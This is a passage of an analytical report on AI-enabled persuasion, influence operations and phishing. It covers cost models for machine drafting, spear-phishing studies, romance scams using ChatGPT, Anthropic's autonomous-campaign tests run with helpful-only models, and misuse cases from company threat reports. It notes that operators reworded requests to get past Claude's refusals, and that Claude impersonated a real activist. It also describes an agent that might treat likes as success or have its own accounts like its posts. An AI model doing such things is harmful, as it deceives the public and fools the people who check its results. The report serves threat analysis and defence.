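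*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with people who persuade others for a living or in competitions. The models moved British participants' opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The models also beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect reliably larger than the models' average.

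The models' advantage came largely from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and pace, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them and studied their methods. Even a weak model can write faster than a person, so part of the advantage over human persuaders does not depend on having the best model, though a weak model might run out of relevant things to say.

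Five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as the fundraisers did, relative to people who had talked about something else. Participants were giving away part of a £1 bonus, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model could talk someone out of their savings.

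All of these experiments used paid volunteers, and most of the evidence on scale and training comes from British political issues. The participants gave the model their attention, which is hard to get outside an experiment. They had usually not been told to expect deception, and they had no money at risk and little reason to check the model's claims. The effects on people who scroll past political arguments, or who already distrust the sender, could be much smaller. The latest experiments ended in May 2026, so they do not cover later models.

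### What an actor with a small model can do

Someone who only wants to publish short political messages loses little persuasiveness by using a small model. By 2024, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters could write messages that were about as persuasive as those of the best commercial models.

In conversation, a small model is at more of a disadvantage. Without special training, the eight-billion-parameter Llama had about 70% of the effect of the older GPT-4o and about half that of the newer one. Tuning made it as persuasive as the older version, but the newer one was still well ahead. The University of Oxford's (2025) announcement of the British results quoted Kobi Hackenburg as saying that tuning can make even a tiny, freely available model as persuasive as a huge commercial one, which is true here only of the older GPT-4o.

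Training the small model to imitate good conversations did not make it reliably more persuasive. The improvement came from a reward model, a version of GPT-4o tuned through OpenAI's service. A propagandist who wanted to repeat this training entirely outside a developer's control would have to build the reward model from an open-weight model, and nobody has shown how well a small one would work. Each reply would also require a dozen drafts, though a model of this size can produce them with little compute.

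The data would be harder to get. The researchers needed tens of thousands of conversations and had to measure people's opinions before and after each one. A state or a large political firm could pay for that, but most small groups could not. Hackenburg and Wagner's team withheld most of its transcripts, partly because they contain personal data and partly because others could use them to train persuasive models. If someone released such data, or a reward model trained on it, a small group could skip the most expensive step.

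Until then, better instructions are the cheapest way for such a group to make a model more persuasive. Telling a model to use more facts costs nothing, and in the British experiments it raised persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in computation would. The same instruction can backfire, as it did with GPT-5, so the group would have to test it on the model it had.

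## Cost and skill: when machine drafting pays

A text generator can be worth misusing even if its messages are no more convincing than a person's, because it may produce them for less money and require less skill from the user. In the decision model, this lowers the cost of an attempt, c. How far c falls depends on wages, how many of the drafts are usable, and whether the user could have written the text without the generator.

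### The cost of a usable text

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, compared a propagandist who pays people to write social media posts with one who pays them to check a model's drafts. Suppose a writer earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts in that time, so each post costs w/L. If reviewing a draft (including the time it takes to prompt the model) is k times as fast as writing a post, each draft costs w/(kL) in labour, plus a model fee f. When only a share p of the drafts is usable, the team needs 1/p drafts for every post it publishes. The human–machine team is therefore cheaper than the writer if

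(w/(kL) + f) ÷ p < w/L.

If the fee is negligible, the labour per usable post falls to 1/(kp) of what it was, and machine drafting pays once p exceeds 1/k. If the fee is included, p must exceed 1/k + fL/w.

For example, suppose someone can write 15 posts an hour or review 90 drafts, so k is 6. If half of the drafts are usable, this person publishes 45 posts an hour, three times as many as before, and the labour cost of each falls by two-thirds. If only one draft in six is usable, the person publishes 15 posts an hour, the same as without the machine.

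Musser took wage and output figures from job advertisements and press reports about Russian propaganda outfits, mainly the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg. Their staff earned between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour, so a human-written post cost about 44 cents on average. The model fee for a short post was between 0.06 and 2.4 cents. Nobody had measured k for propagandists, so Musser used a range of 2 to 10, based on experiments with programmers.

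Because these inputs were uncertain, Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of them. On average, machine drafting became cheaper once about 25% of the drafts were usable, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. Nearly all of that spread came from k. The formula gives a similar average because, over Musser's range, 1/k contributes about 20 percentage points and the model fee about four.

If 75% of the drafts were usable, the cost of each post fell by just over two-thirds on average. Over a campaign of ten million posts, that would save about $3 million, though the interval runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

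### Why an unreliable model is often good enough

The table below uses the middle of each of Musser's ranges. The writer earns $5.47 an hour and writes 15 posts an hour, so a post written without the model costs 36.5 cents. The writer reviews drafts six times as fast as writing posts, and the model fee is about one cent per draft.

| Share of drafts usable | Posts per hour of work | Cost per post | Change from writing by hand |
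|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 70.8 cents | 94% more |
| 25% | 22.5 | 28.3 cents | 22% less |
| 50% | 45 | 14.2 cents | 61% less |
| 75% | 67.5 | 9.4 cents | 74% less |
| 100% | 90 | 7.1 cents | 81% less |

A model that fails half the time already provides most of the saving. Raising the share of usable drafts from 25% to 50% saves 14 cents a post, but raising it from 75% to 100% saves only about two. In the 2021 propaganda experiment described earlier, 16 of GPT-3's 18 articles made the intended claim, which Musser counts as a success rate of 89%. That is a low standard for an article, but the result suggests that GPT-3 was already so reliable at simple propaganda that further improvement in reliability would save little. A better model could still cut costs by making review quicker or unnecessary.

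By the same arithmetic, a state has little reason to build an excellent model of its own. Musser compared a freely available model that cost $600 to adapt and produced usable drafts 85% of the time with a new model that cost $4.6 million to train and produced usable drafts every time. The expensive model paid off only after about 410 million posts. Twitter's published records of accounts it removed contain roughly 17 million tweets each from operations linked to Serbia and Saudi Arabia, the highest totals for any country. Those records cover only parts of 2018 to 2021 and miss much of the activity.

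The real savings could be well below two-thirds. Musser cites a study in which call-centre workers became 14% more efficient with a language model, and another in which professionals finished tasks in 37% less time. In a third study, programmers accepted a quarter of the model's suggestions and became only 6% more efficient, just past the break-even point.

Drafting is also only part of a campaign's cost. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 producing almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at the height of its 2016 campaign. That is about 2.5 pieces per person per week. In 2022, a Russian outfit expected each employee to write 200 comments in a shift. The two figures may count different things, but the 400 people probably did much besides writing. If drafting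 made up a fifth of a campaign's costs, cutting drafting costs by two-thirds would lower the total by only about 13%.

Propagandists don't always choose the cheapest method. Analysts in the 2010s expected Russia to use deepfakes (realistic fake images and videos) widely, but these remained a minor part of its campaigns until easy-to-use image generators appeared. Musser suggests that ease of use may affect what propagandists adopt more than capability does. A government department whose budget depends on its number of staff could even have a reason to avoid saving labour.

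### A propaganda site that stopped copying

DC Weekly, the Russian-linked news site mentioned earlier, had no writers for a model to replace. Until September 2023 it copied articles from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and RT, usually changing little more than the name of the source. These articles made the site look like a real newspaper, so it could slip in invented stories, such as one about Ukraine's president buying luxury yachts. From 20 September the site used a language model to rewrite the articles it copied.

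Copying a page costs even less than reviewing a draft, so Musser's savings do not apply to a site that had been copying articles. In *Generative propaganda*, Morgan Wack and colleagues nevertheless found, from 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023, that the site's daily output was 2.4 times as high with the model as in earlier, busier months. They chose those months as the baseline because the site had published unusually little in the two months just before the change, and comparing against that period would have exaggerated the increase.

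The model probably helped DC Weekly by giving it more articles it could use. A site that copies articles word for word needs sources that already share its slant. With a model to translate and reframe articles, DC Weekly could use Russian-language state media and ordinary Fox News reports. The model also scored source articles for importance, presumably to help the operators choose among them.

The range of topics also seems to have widened, although the main measure of this is indirect. Wack and colleagues used software to sort the text into 28 topics, then used entropy to measure how evenly each article was spread across them. An article on a single topic has an entropy of zero. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which mainly shows that individual articles mixed more topics. That could happen even if the site covered the same subjects as before. The new sources are better evidence of a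 wider range. Articles also dealt more with guns and crime, even after the researchers adjusted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

The extra volume did not noticeably weaken the articles. The test had 880 readers but used only ten articles from each period, so it could have missed a modest loss of quality.

DC Weekly's operators do not appear to have checked the drafts carefully. They published some articles with the model's notes attached, including one explaining that the text favoured Republicans and Donald Trump. Another named GPT-3, by then a three-year-old model, as the source of the text. These mistakes helped researchers date the change but did not stop the site from operating.

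This evidence comes from one site, and Wack and colleagues cannot rule out that something else changed at the same time. If the operators also hired staff or received more money that September, the model would account for less of the extra output.

### Phishing emails written for one target

A model could save more labour in spear phishing than in writing social media posts, because a spear phisher has to research each victim before writing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this work a model could take over. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, telling them they would receive targeted marketing emails. Each person received one of four kinds of email, and the researchers recorded who clicked the link.

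The control group received an ordinary scam email, and 12% clicked. A second group received an email offering research jobs, written by human experts, and 54% clicked. For a third group, GPT-4o searched the web for each person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an individual email from the results, with no human help, and 54% clicked. In the last group, a human could correct the profile or the email before it was sent, and 56% clicked.

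With about 25 people in each group, a difference of two percentage points amounts to less than one person. The study shows that automated emails did far better than the control email, but it is too small to show that they matched the experts' precisely. The tasks also differed, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the model wrote a separate one for each recipient. A single email worked for the experts because everyone in the group was interested in research, but it would work less well for a more varied group.

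Heiding and colleagues also researched and wrote to four people by hand, which took about 34 minutes per person. Checking and correcting the model's work took 2 minutes 41 seconds. Full automation needed no human time for each email and cost about four cents in model fees. Checking a draft that needed no fixes took about a minute, so k is about 34 for a reviewer who only accepts or rejects drafts. Machine drafting would then save time if more than about one email in 34 were usable. For social media posts, which take only a few minutes to write by hand, a much larger share of drafts would have to be usable.

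Models had already improved well beyond that. When the researchers graded the fully automated emails afterwards, they would have left 71% unchanged, and nearly all the rest needed only a few words changed. They would have left 25% of the emails they generated in 2023 unchanged, and the rest needed work to be credible or relevant. But the 2023 percentages are all multiples of 25, so they may be based on as few as four emails.

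The researchers then estimated whether such phishing would be profitable. They assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136. Lacking data on how often clicks lead to fraud, they used 2.35%, the typical rate at which clicks become sales in legitimate marketing. An automated email would then bring in about $1.72 on average and cost about 14 cents, including a minute of labour at the average Russian wage. An attacker would recover the estimated $16,120 cost of building the system after about 10,200 emails, or about 54,000 if only 0.6% of clicks led to a successful fraud.

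By the same method, an expert's email loses about a dollar, because it earns about as much as an automated one but takes half an hour to prepare. This comparison is unfair to the experts, since it uses the click rate of an email sent to a group but counts the labour as if each email were written for one person. Half an hour of work at the Russian wage, spread over 25 recipients, costs about 11 cents per recipient, roughly what the automated email costs. The model's advantage is with people who have too little in common to receive the same message.

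The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same click rates from the same number of people, so it is not a replication. The best later evidence comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), which tested about 7,700 people. According to Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026), they were employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. Czybik and colleagues started with only email addresses, which they used as search terms, whereas Heiding and colleagues' volunteers had stated their university and field when they signed up.

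According to the security company Phishing Tackle, personalised emails got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three US cents each. The advantage was smaller than in the 2024 experiment, where automated emails got four and a half times as many clicks as the control, but this larger study is much stronger evidence that cheap personalisation works because it tested a whole workforce. It compared personalised emails with generic ones, so it doesn't show whether a model matches a skilled human attacker.

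Clicks are only part of a successful attack. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes an earlier study in which nearly 10% of recipients went on to reveal their login details. Machine-written emails again did as well as human-written ones. People who had fallen for previous campaigns were two to three times as likely to be fooled again, even after training.

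### Scams across a language barrier

Many fraudsters could not have written the text themselves, even slowly, because they do not speak the victim's language. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam called "Date Bait" that very likely operated from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia.

The scammers ran social media advertisements for an invented dating agency. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent interested men to the messaging app Telegram, where human workers and automated replies kept them talking. A "mentor" then took over and pressed the victim to pay for a series of "missions", using ChatGPT to write and translate emotional messages. Each payment was larger than the last, and at the end the scammers invented extra fees to extract as much as they could.

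The network also used ChatGPT to translate between its Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking scam-centre workers. A Chinese-speaking manager could therefore run a scam in Indonesia without hiring bilingual team leaders. The workers' messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

In a second scam from the same report, "False Witness", translation was the most common use of ChatGPT. The scammers posed as American law firms and offered to recover money people had lost to earlier frauds. They had the model translate messages to and from their victims, sometimes asking for "American English" or the style of a lawyer. A worker with no English or legal training could then hold a conversation that would otherwise have required both.

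Musser's break-even point does not apply to these workers because they cannot pick out the bad drafts in a language they do not read. In a conversation of 300 messages, the victim receives 30 bad translations if 90% are good, and three if 99% are good.

Interviews with industry insiders suggest that this use is widespread. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) spoke to 145 people from Southeast Asian romance scams, most of them trafficking survivors whom the gangs had forced to work. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people interviewed from then on said they had used ChatGPT every day. They routinely used it to polish their tone, translate, and draft replies from pasted chat history. The workers targeted speakers of languages including Arabic, Portuguese and Italian. The researchers reached the 34 through charities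 and personal contacts, so this group may not represent the whole industry.

Unskilled people could already do scam work before ChatGPT, because the gangs gave new workers weeks of training and scripts to copy and paste. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did this scripted chat. ChatGPT mainly helped them write in more languages and sound more natural. Senior staff still persuaded victims to hand over large sums, and the gangs did not want a machine to take over that job.

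### When the price of the model matters

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the price of a given level of model performance falls about 13-fold a year. They compared the cheapest ways to reach a given score at different dates on five tests of mathematics, science and games. On one science exam, the price of scoring 75% fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later.

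Other estimates differ, partly because they use different tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price fell by a factor of five to ten a year, and cites earlier estimates ranging from a factor of about three to 1,000. None of these tests measures how well a model writes a phishing email or keeps up a false identity, so the price of those abilities may have fallen at a different rate.

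Even a 13-fold fall in the model fee saves a human–machine team little. In the earlier example with 75% of drafts usable, cutting the fee from one cent to a thirteenth of a cent lowers the cost of a post from 9.4 cents to 8.2. Further cuts can save almost nothing, because the reviewer's wages account for 8.1 cents. Wages are also the larger cost when a person checks an email. At the average Russian wage, the 2 minutes 41 seconds of checking in Heiding and colleagues' study would cost about 24 cents, six times the model fee.

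Fees matter more when no person checks the text and few messages succeed. A fully automated phishing email cost Heiding and colleagues about five cents, four for the model and one for the web domains needed to avoid spam filters. If each success brings in $136, the sender breaks even when one email in 2,720 succeeds. If the model fee were 13 times lower, the sender would break even at about one in 10,000, and the web domains would cost more than the model. Cheaper models therefore make it worthwhile to send personal messages to people who are very unlikely to respond.

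Model fees can also matter when labour costs the employer almost nothing. The people Gressel and colleagues interviewed said cost was the main obstacle to automating the whole conversation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model billed by use. Those interviews ended in 2025. If the price of suitable models has since fallen at anything like Epoch AI's rate, the gangs may no longer save money by using people.

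A gang might also pay more for a model if it brought in more money. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, a human and a language model posing as one. At the end, 46% installed an app when the model recommended it, and 18% did when the human recommended it. But the human partners were university employees with six hours of training, and practised scammers might have done much better.

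## From drafting text to running a campaign

A fraudster can already send phishing emails that nobody has checked, but running an influence operation takes much more than sending text. Somebody has to choose the audience, set up accounts, publish on schedule, respond when a platform removes accounts, and work out whether the campaign is having an effect. A text generator can do some of this work as part of an agent, a program that gives a model a goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code. The model writes a plan and then a command. The program runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. This repeats until the model writes that the task is finished or someone stops it.

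The model still predicts text, as GPT-2 did, but some of that text now triggers other software. An agent can also keep notes in files and reread them in later sessions, so its user does not have to repeat the instructions. The person in a human–machine team now sets a goal, checks the results occasionally, and steps in when something goes wrong, instead of prompting for and editing each text.

### The cost of checking

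Musser's cost estimates assume that a person reads every draft. In the earlier example, where 75% of drafts were usable, the reviewer's wages made up most of the 9.4 cents that each post cost. If the propagandist checked only one draft in 20 and published the rest unread, and the model fee stayed the same, the cost per usable post would fall to about 1.7 cents. The real saving would probably be smaller, because an agent also uses computation to plan and read results.

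Without a person checking every draft, about a quarter of the published posts would be faulty, so reliability matters more than it did for drafting. Making every draft usable saved little when a person checked everything, but now it would eliminate the faulty posts. The benefit depends on the campaign. DC Weekly kept operating after it published the model's notes by mistake, but a fake friend who makes an equally obvious mistake in a private conversation may lose the target.

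### The work besides writing

The nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report include examples of Claude helping with nearly every part of a campaign.

| Task | Example of Claude's part in it |
|---|---|
| Planning | Wrote campaign plans and manuals for Iranian state-aligned institutions |
| Managing staff | Drafted contracts for a pro-Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic and recommended which employees to keep |
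| Choosing targets | Built a system for targeting voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies |
| Creating personas | Invented biographies for reporters who did not exist |
| Posting and avoiding removal | Helped build and run a network of about 1,000 fake accounts |
| Talking to targets | Held live conversations in the name of a real Iranian activist |
| Measuring results | Built dashboards that counted views and likes |

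Some of the automation involved no planning by a model. One person in rural Bangladesh wrote a program that asked Claude for fake news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The totals, at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, imply about 100 batches. Another script scheduled the finished videos on YouTube far in advance. Anthropic calls the operation semi-autonomous, but simple looping and scheduling replaced most of the human work. A programmer could have built the same loop around a much older model, though the Bengali would probably have been worse.

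An operation that Anthropic linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, came closer to using an agent in the full sense. Its members shared an agent whose memory files held approved sources, banned words and other standing instructions, so it could keep producing material without a person directing each session. They had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and talk politics with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an agent. The group automated much of the production but kept close control over the message. A committee had to approve content, and correctors passed it up to managers.

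### Anthropic's tests of autonomous campaigns

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) introduced a test of whether a model could run an influence operation by itself. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of each model, with less of the training that makes models refuse harmful requests, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Each model acted as an agent with tools for a simulated social media platform, where it faced moderation and opponents who pushed back.

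Anthropic tested two scenarios. In the voter suppression scenario, the agent had to run a fake grassroots campaign to lower turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate. In the polarisation scenario, it had to find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with emotional messages. Each scenario had 70 success criteria, and the score was the average share of these that the model met.

| Model, without safeguards | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
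|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |

Later that month, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported that, without safeguards, only Mythos Preview and the newer Opus 4.7 had completed more than half of the tasks. This presumably refers to both scenarios together, since Opus 4.6 had passed half on voter suppression alone. Mythos Preview averaged 50.8% across the two scenarios and Opus 4.6 averaged 44%.

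Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview would still need substantial human direction for most operational steps. It was weak at managing personas and account networks and at coordinating what they published. Outside evaluators reached similar conclusions. The models with their normal safety training scored close to 0% because they generally refused to start.

For the release of Opus 5 in July, Anthropic made the test harder and more realistic. The agent now had to obtain what it needed to open accounts, could read replies to its posts, and sometimes received a new objective halfway through. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reported the median score, out of 32, at the highest level, which had the largest campaigns. These scores can't be compared with the percentages from April. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 added that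 model's scores on the same test.

| Model, without safeguards | Voter suppression (out of 32) | Polarisation (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Opus 5.5 was released three weeks after Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, it was slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1 on this test but more capable than Opus 5. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Mythos 5.1.

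Anthropic compares such results with two levels of capability. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run a deceptive operation from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

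Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The score was close to the test's maximum, so the test could no longer distinguish between models near the threshold. Because Claude simulated the targets, the test also could not show whether real people would come to trust the agent or keep a changed belief.

### The Malaysian election platform

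Anthropic linked the most complete campaign system in its September report to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company. The company presented the system as a defence against disinformation but sold access to it for influence operations. Its developers used Claude to build the system, which combined census data, election results and millions of voter records. The system profiled voters in each constituency and targeted divisions over race, religion and royalty.

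The platform also had about 1,000 fake accounts on X and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. The site published rewritten Malaysian news under invented bylines, along with articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets without naming the source. The operators fabricated intelligence dossiers about an opposition politician and civil-society groups.

The platform's documentation called it a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". Anthropic found material on several platforms but no evidence that it had spread into authentic communities. The operators sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

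The case is strong evidence that Claude can help a small company build most parts of an influence operation, but much weaker evidence that it can act autonomously, because people chose the country, the targets and the allegations. One user asked for a million artificial views in support of the prime minister. A dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official's account, but these were the platform's own figures, which Anthropic could not verify. Even if they were accurate, artificial views would not show that anyone had been persuaded.

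The platform also shows why the near-total refusal rate in Anthropic's tests can make misuse look less likely than it is. In the tests, the agent received an openly malicious assignment, such as suppressing votes. The Malaysian operators could instead ask for a database, a dashboard or a news rewriter, each of which has honest uses. If Claude refused, they could reword the request.

AI has acted more autonomously in hacking. In most of the cyber operations in the same report, AI carried out or coordinated the work, and some agents attacked several victims in parallel for hours or days. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which was published the same month and covers misuse of Gemini and other companies' tools, describes a similar general trend in its subtitle, "From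 Prompting to Autonomy".

Agents may be better suited to hacking than to propaganda because an agent finds out almost at once whether a stolen password works. A propaganda agent can count likes, but it has no quick way to tell whether anyone has changed their mind. If it treats likes as success, it may learn to please people who already agree, or to have its own accounts like its posts.

Greater autonomy does not necessarily mean greater harm. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions.

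### A steady rise or a threshold

The test scores suggest a fairly steady rise, although the ranking of models differs between the two scenarios. Anthropic's assessment changed more abruptly. In July it described Opus 5, which scored 23.5 and 26.0, as "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation". By September it placed Mythos 5.1, which scored only 6 and 2.5 points higher, in the Tier 2 range. Part of the apparent jump comes from dividing a continuous scale into tiers.

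We also have reason to expect a real threshold when a model works alone. Suppose a campaign takes n steps, the model gets each one right with probability q, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the campaign. The chance of finishing without help is qⁿ. The table uses 50 steps and invented values of q. Its last column shows the average number of mistakes a supervisor would have to correct, n(1 − q).

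| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 50 steps alone | Corrections needed per campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 95% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 0.05 |

An unsupervised campaign is unlikely to succeed at 95% reliability but more likely than not to succeed at 99%. With a supervisor, the same improvement reduces the number of corrections needed per campaign by two. A supervisor with time for ten corrections a week could run four week-long campaigns at once at 95% reliability, 20 at 99% and 200 at 99.9%.

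Real campaigns can survive more mistakes than this, since losing one account out of 1,000 does not end an operation. The threshold is therefore probably less sharp than the table suggests, at least for campaigns that publish a lot and can tolerate mistakes. It may be sharper for campaigns that depend on one long relationship, where a single mistake can expose the deception.

People made important decisions in all the influence operations in Anthropic's report. Better agents should steadily reduce the labour that operators like these need per campaign. A sudden change is more likely for someone without staff who wants to leave an agent running or run many campaigns at once.

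### What a simulated platform leaves untested

The most obvious weakness of Anthropic's tests is that the targets are simulated. Even the persuasion experiments with real people paid them for their attention, whereas an agent on a real platform would first have to get noticed. A model can therefore earn points for carrying out a campaign well even if it would reach hardly anyone in practice. For example, most of the articles that Anthropic identified from the French agency's fake news sites drew little observable engagement.

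The simulated platform imposed account bans and rate limits, but real operations also face investigators outside the platform. Anthropic found the radio operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner, and a Kenyan campaign after a tip from OpenAI. The test campaigns simulated only a few weeks, but an agent that copes well with automated moderation might still leave a pattern that a journalist notices months later.

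The published scores also compare models only with one another. Estimating marginal risk requires knowing how well a skilled person would do on the same test with an older model and ordinary scheduling software. If that person also scored 29 out of 32, the main advantage of Mythos 5.1 would be saving labour. To measure that advantage, researchers would need to record how many hours each campaign took and how often a person had to step in.

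## Reaching an audience with generated text

Writing a text and getting people to read it are separate steps, and a text generator helps mostly with the first. Someone who publishes 100 posts a day to 500 followers can use a model to publish 1,000, but the same 500 followers will probably scroll past most of the extra posts. In the decision model, a public post's chance of success, s, is the chance that somebody sees it multiplied by the chance that this person responds as the poster hoped. Most of the persuasion experiments described earlier paid people for their attention, so they measured only the chance of the hoped-for response. The chance that somebody sees the post may be close to zero on a real platform.

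### The Breakout Scale

Investigators can rarely find out whether an influence operation changed anyone's mind, so they often record how far its content spread. In 2020, Ben Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* proposed six categories that an investigator can assign from public evidence while an operation is still running. The table gives examples of operations that Anthropic and OpenAI rated in 2026.

| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example |
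|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Chinese accounts on X criticising American data centres and tariffs |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | The French agency's 70 fake news sites |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Posts by the Russian "Rybar" network on X and Telegram |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat the content | The pro-Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic |
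| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people repeat it | A Russian front organisation in Latin America |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence | – |

The scale measures breadth, which can differ from audience size. Anthropic put the one-man fake news business in Bangladesh in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, though it found no sign that they reached anyone beyond those channels. An article on a mainstream news site counts as Category Four even if hardly anyone reads it.

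### The argument that attention is the limit

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. They expect modest effects at best from any increase that models bring in the quantity, quality or personalization of misinformation.

They argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories are already free and easy to find, yet the average internet user sees very few of them. A small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people who distrust institutions, reads most of them. These people can already find as much as they want, and generating more articles doesn't give anyone more time to read.

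Better-made misinformation would also go largely unseen, because most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets. Those outlets can use the same models to improve their own work. Simon and colleagues cite an estimate that misinformation's gain in appeal would have to be 20 to 100 times that of reliable news to shift the balance between the two. To see why the figure is so high, suppose people read 50 reliable articles for every misleading one. If misleading articles became twice as appealing and people read two instead, these would still make up less than 4% of their reading.

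A model can personalise a message, but it does not improve the advertising systems that deliver it. Tailored political messages have also had small effects, and the later British experiments on conversation found the same.

Their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media, and they accept that the effect could be larger elsewhere. In a footnote, they set aside the possibility of chatbots befriending large numbers of people and then misleading them, which they considered entirely speculative in 2023.

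### Nearly 9,000 articles with few readers

The network run by the French agency LKM Company is a good test of the argument about quantity. The agency registered the domains for about 70 fake news sites within ten weeks in mid-2025. It paired each site with an account on X and added more than 250 fake accounts to comment on the articles. The prompts to Claude set each article's format and length and required three or four links to other pages on the same site, to raise its search ranking. The sites used made-up reporters and took whichever political side suited the client.

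Few people seem to have engaged with the network's nearly 9,000 articles. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because the content had not spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts. The page about the Democratic Republic of Congo was the most shared, but many of the network's fake followers posed as people connected to that country, so its popularity is poor evidence of real demand.

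Someone who publishes a lot might still hope that a few pieces will spread widely by luck. If each article had an independent 1 in 3,000 chance of doing so, a network of this size would have about three successes on average and only a 5% chance of none. The real chance was therefore probably lower, assuming Anthropic would have noticed a success. However, new sites take time to attract readers and climb the search rankings, and Anthropic banned the account before the network could build an audience. The result shows that publishing a large volume of text does not attract readers quickly, but the same sites might have done better after two years.

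Other operations had plenty of text without needing a model to write it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake research institute that claimed to have experts such as Francis Fukuyama. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site, and these typically got few views.

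### The same batch of posts from different accounts

A Russian operation that OpenAI called "Fish Food" comes close to an experiment on how distribution affects the reach of generated text. A user linked to Rybar, a network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, asked ChatGPT for seven posts in a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

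OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than whether a model had written the posts. Since all six posts came from one prompt, differences in the model's ability cannot explain the gap in views. But nobody assigned the posts to accounts at random, and their wording differed, so some may have been more interesting than others. The larger account had about 700 times as many followers, but its post got about 2,600 times as many views, so something besides follower count also affected the views.

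Views can vary just as much on one account. In its 2025 follow-up on an operation called "Stop News", OpenAI described a TikTok channel with an AI-generated newsreader and about 1,900 followers. The channel's most popular video had 63,300 views and its least popular had 87. A platform's recommendation system can evidently show a small account's videos to many people who don't follow it. OpenAI found no sign that people shared the videos elsewhere or that other media cited them.

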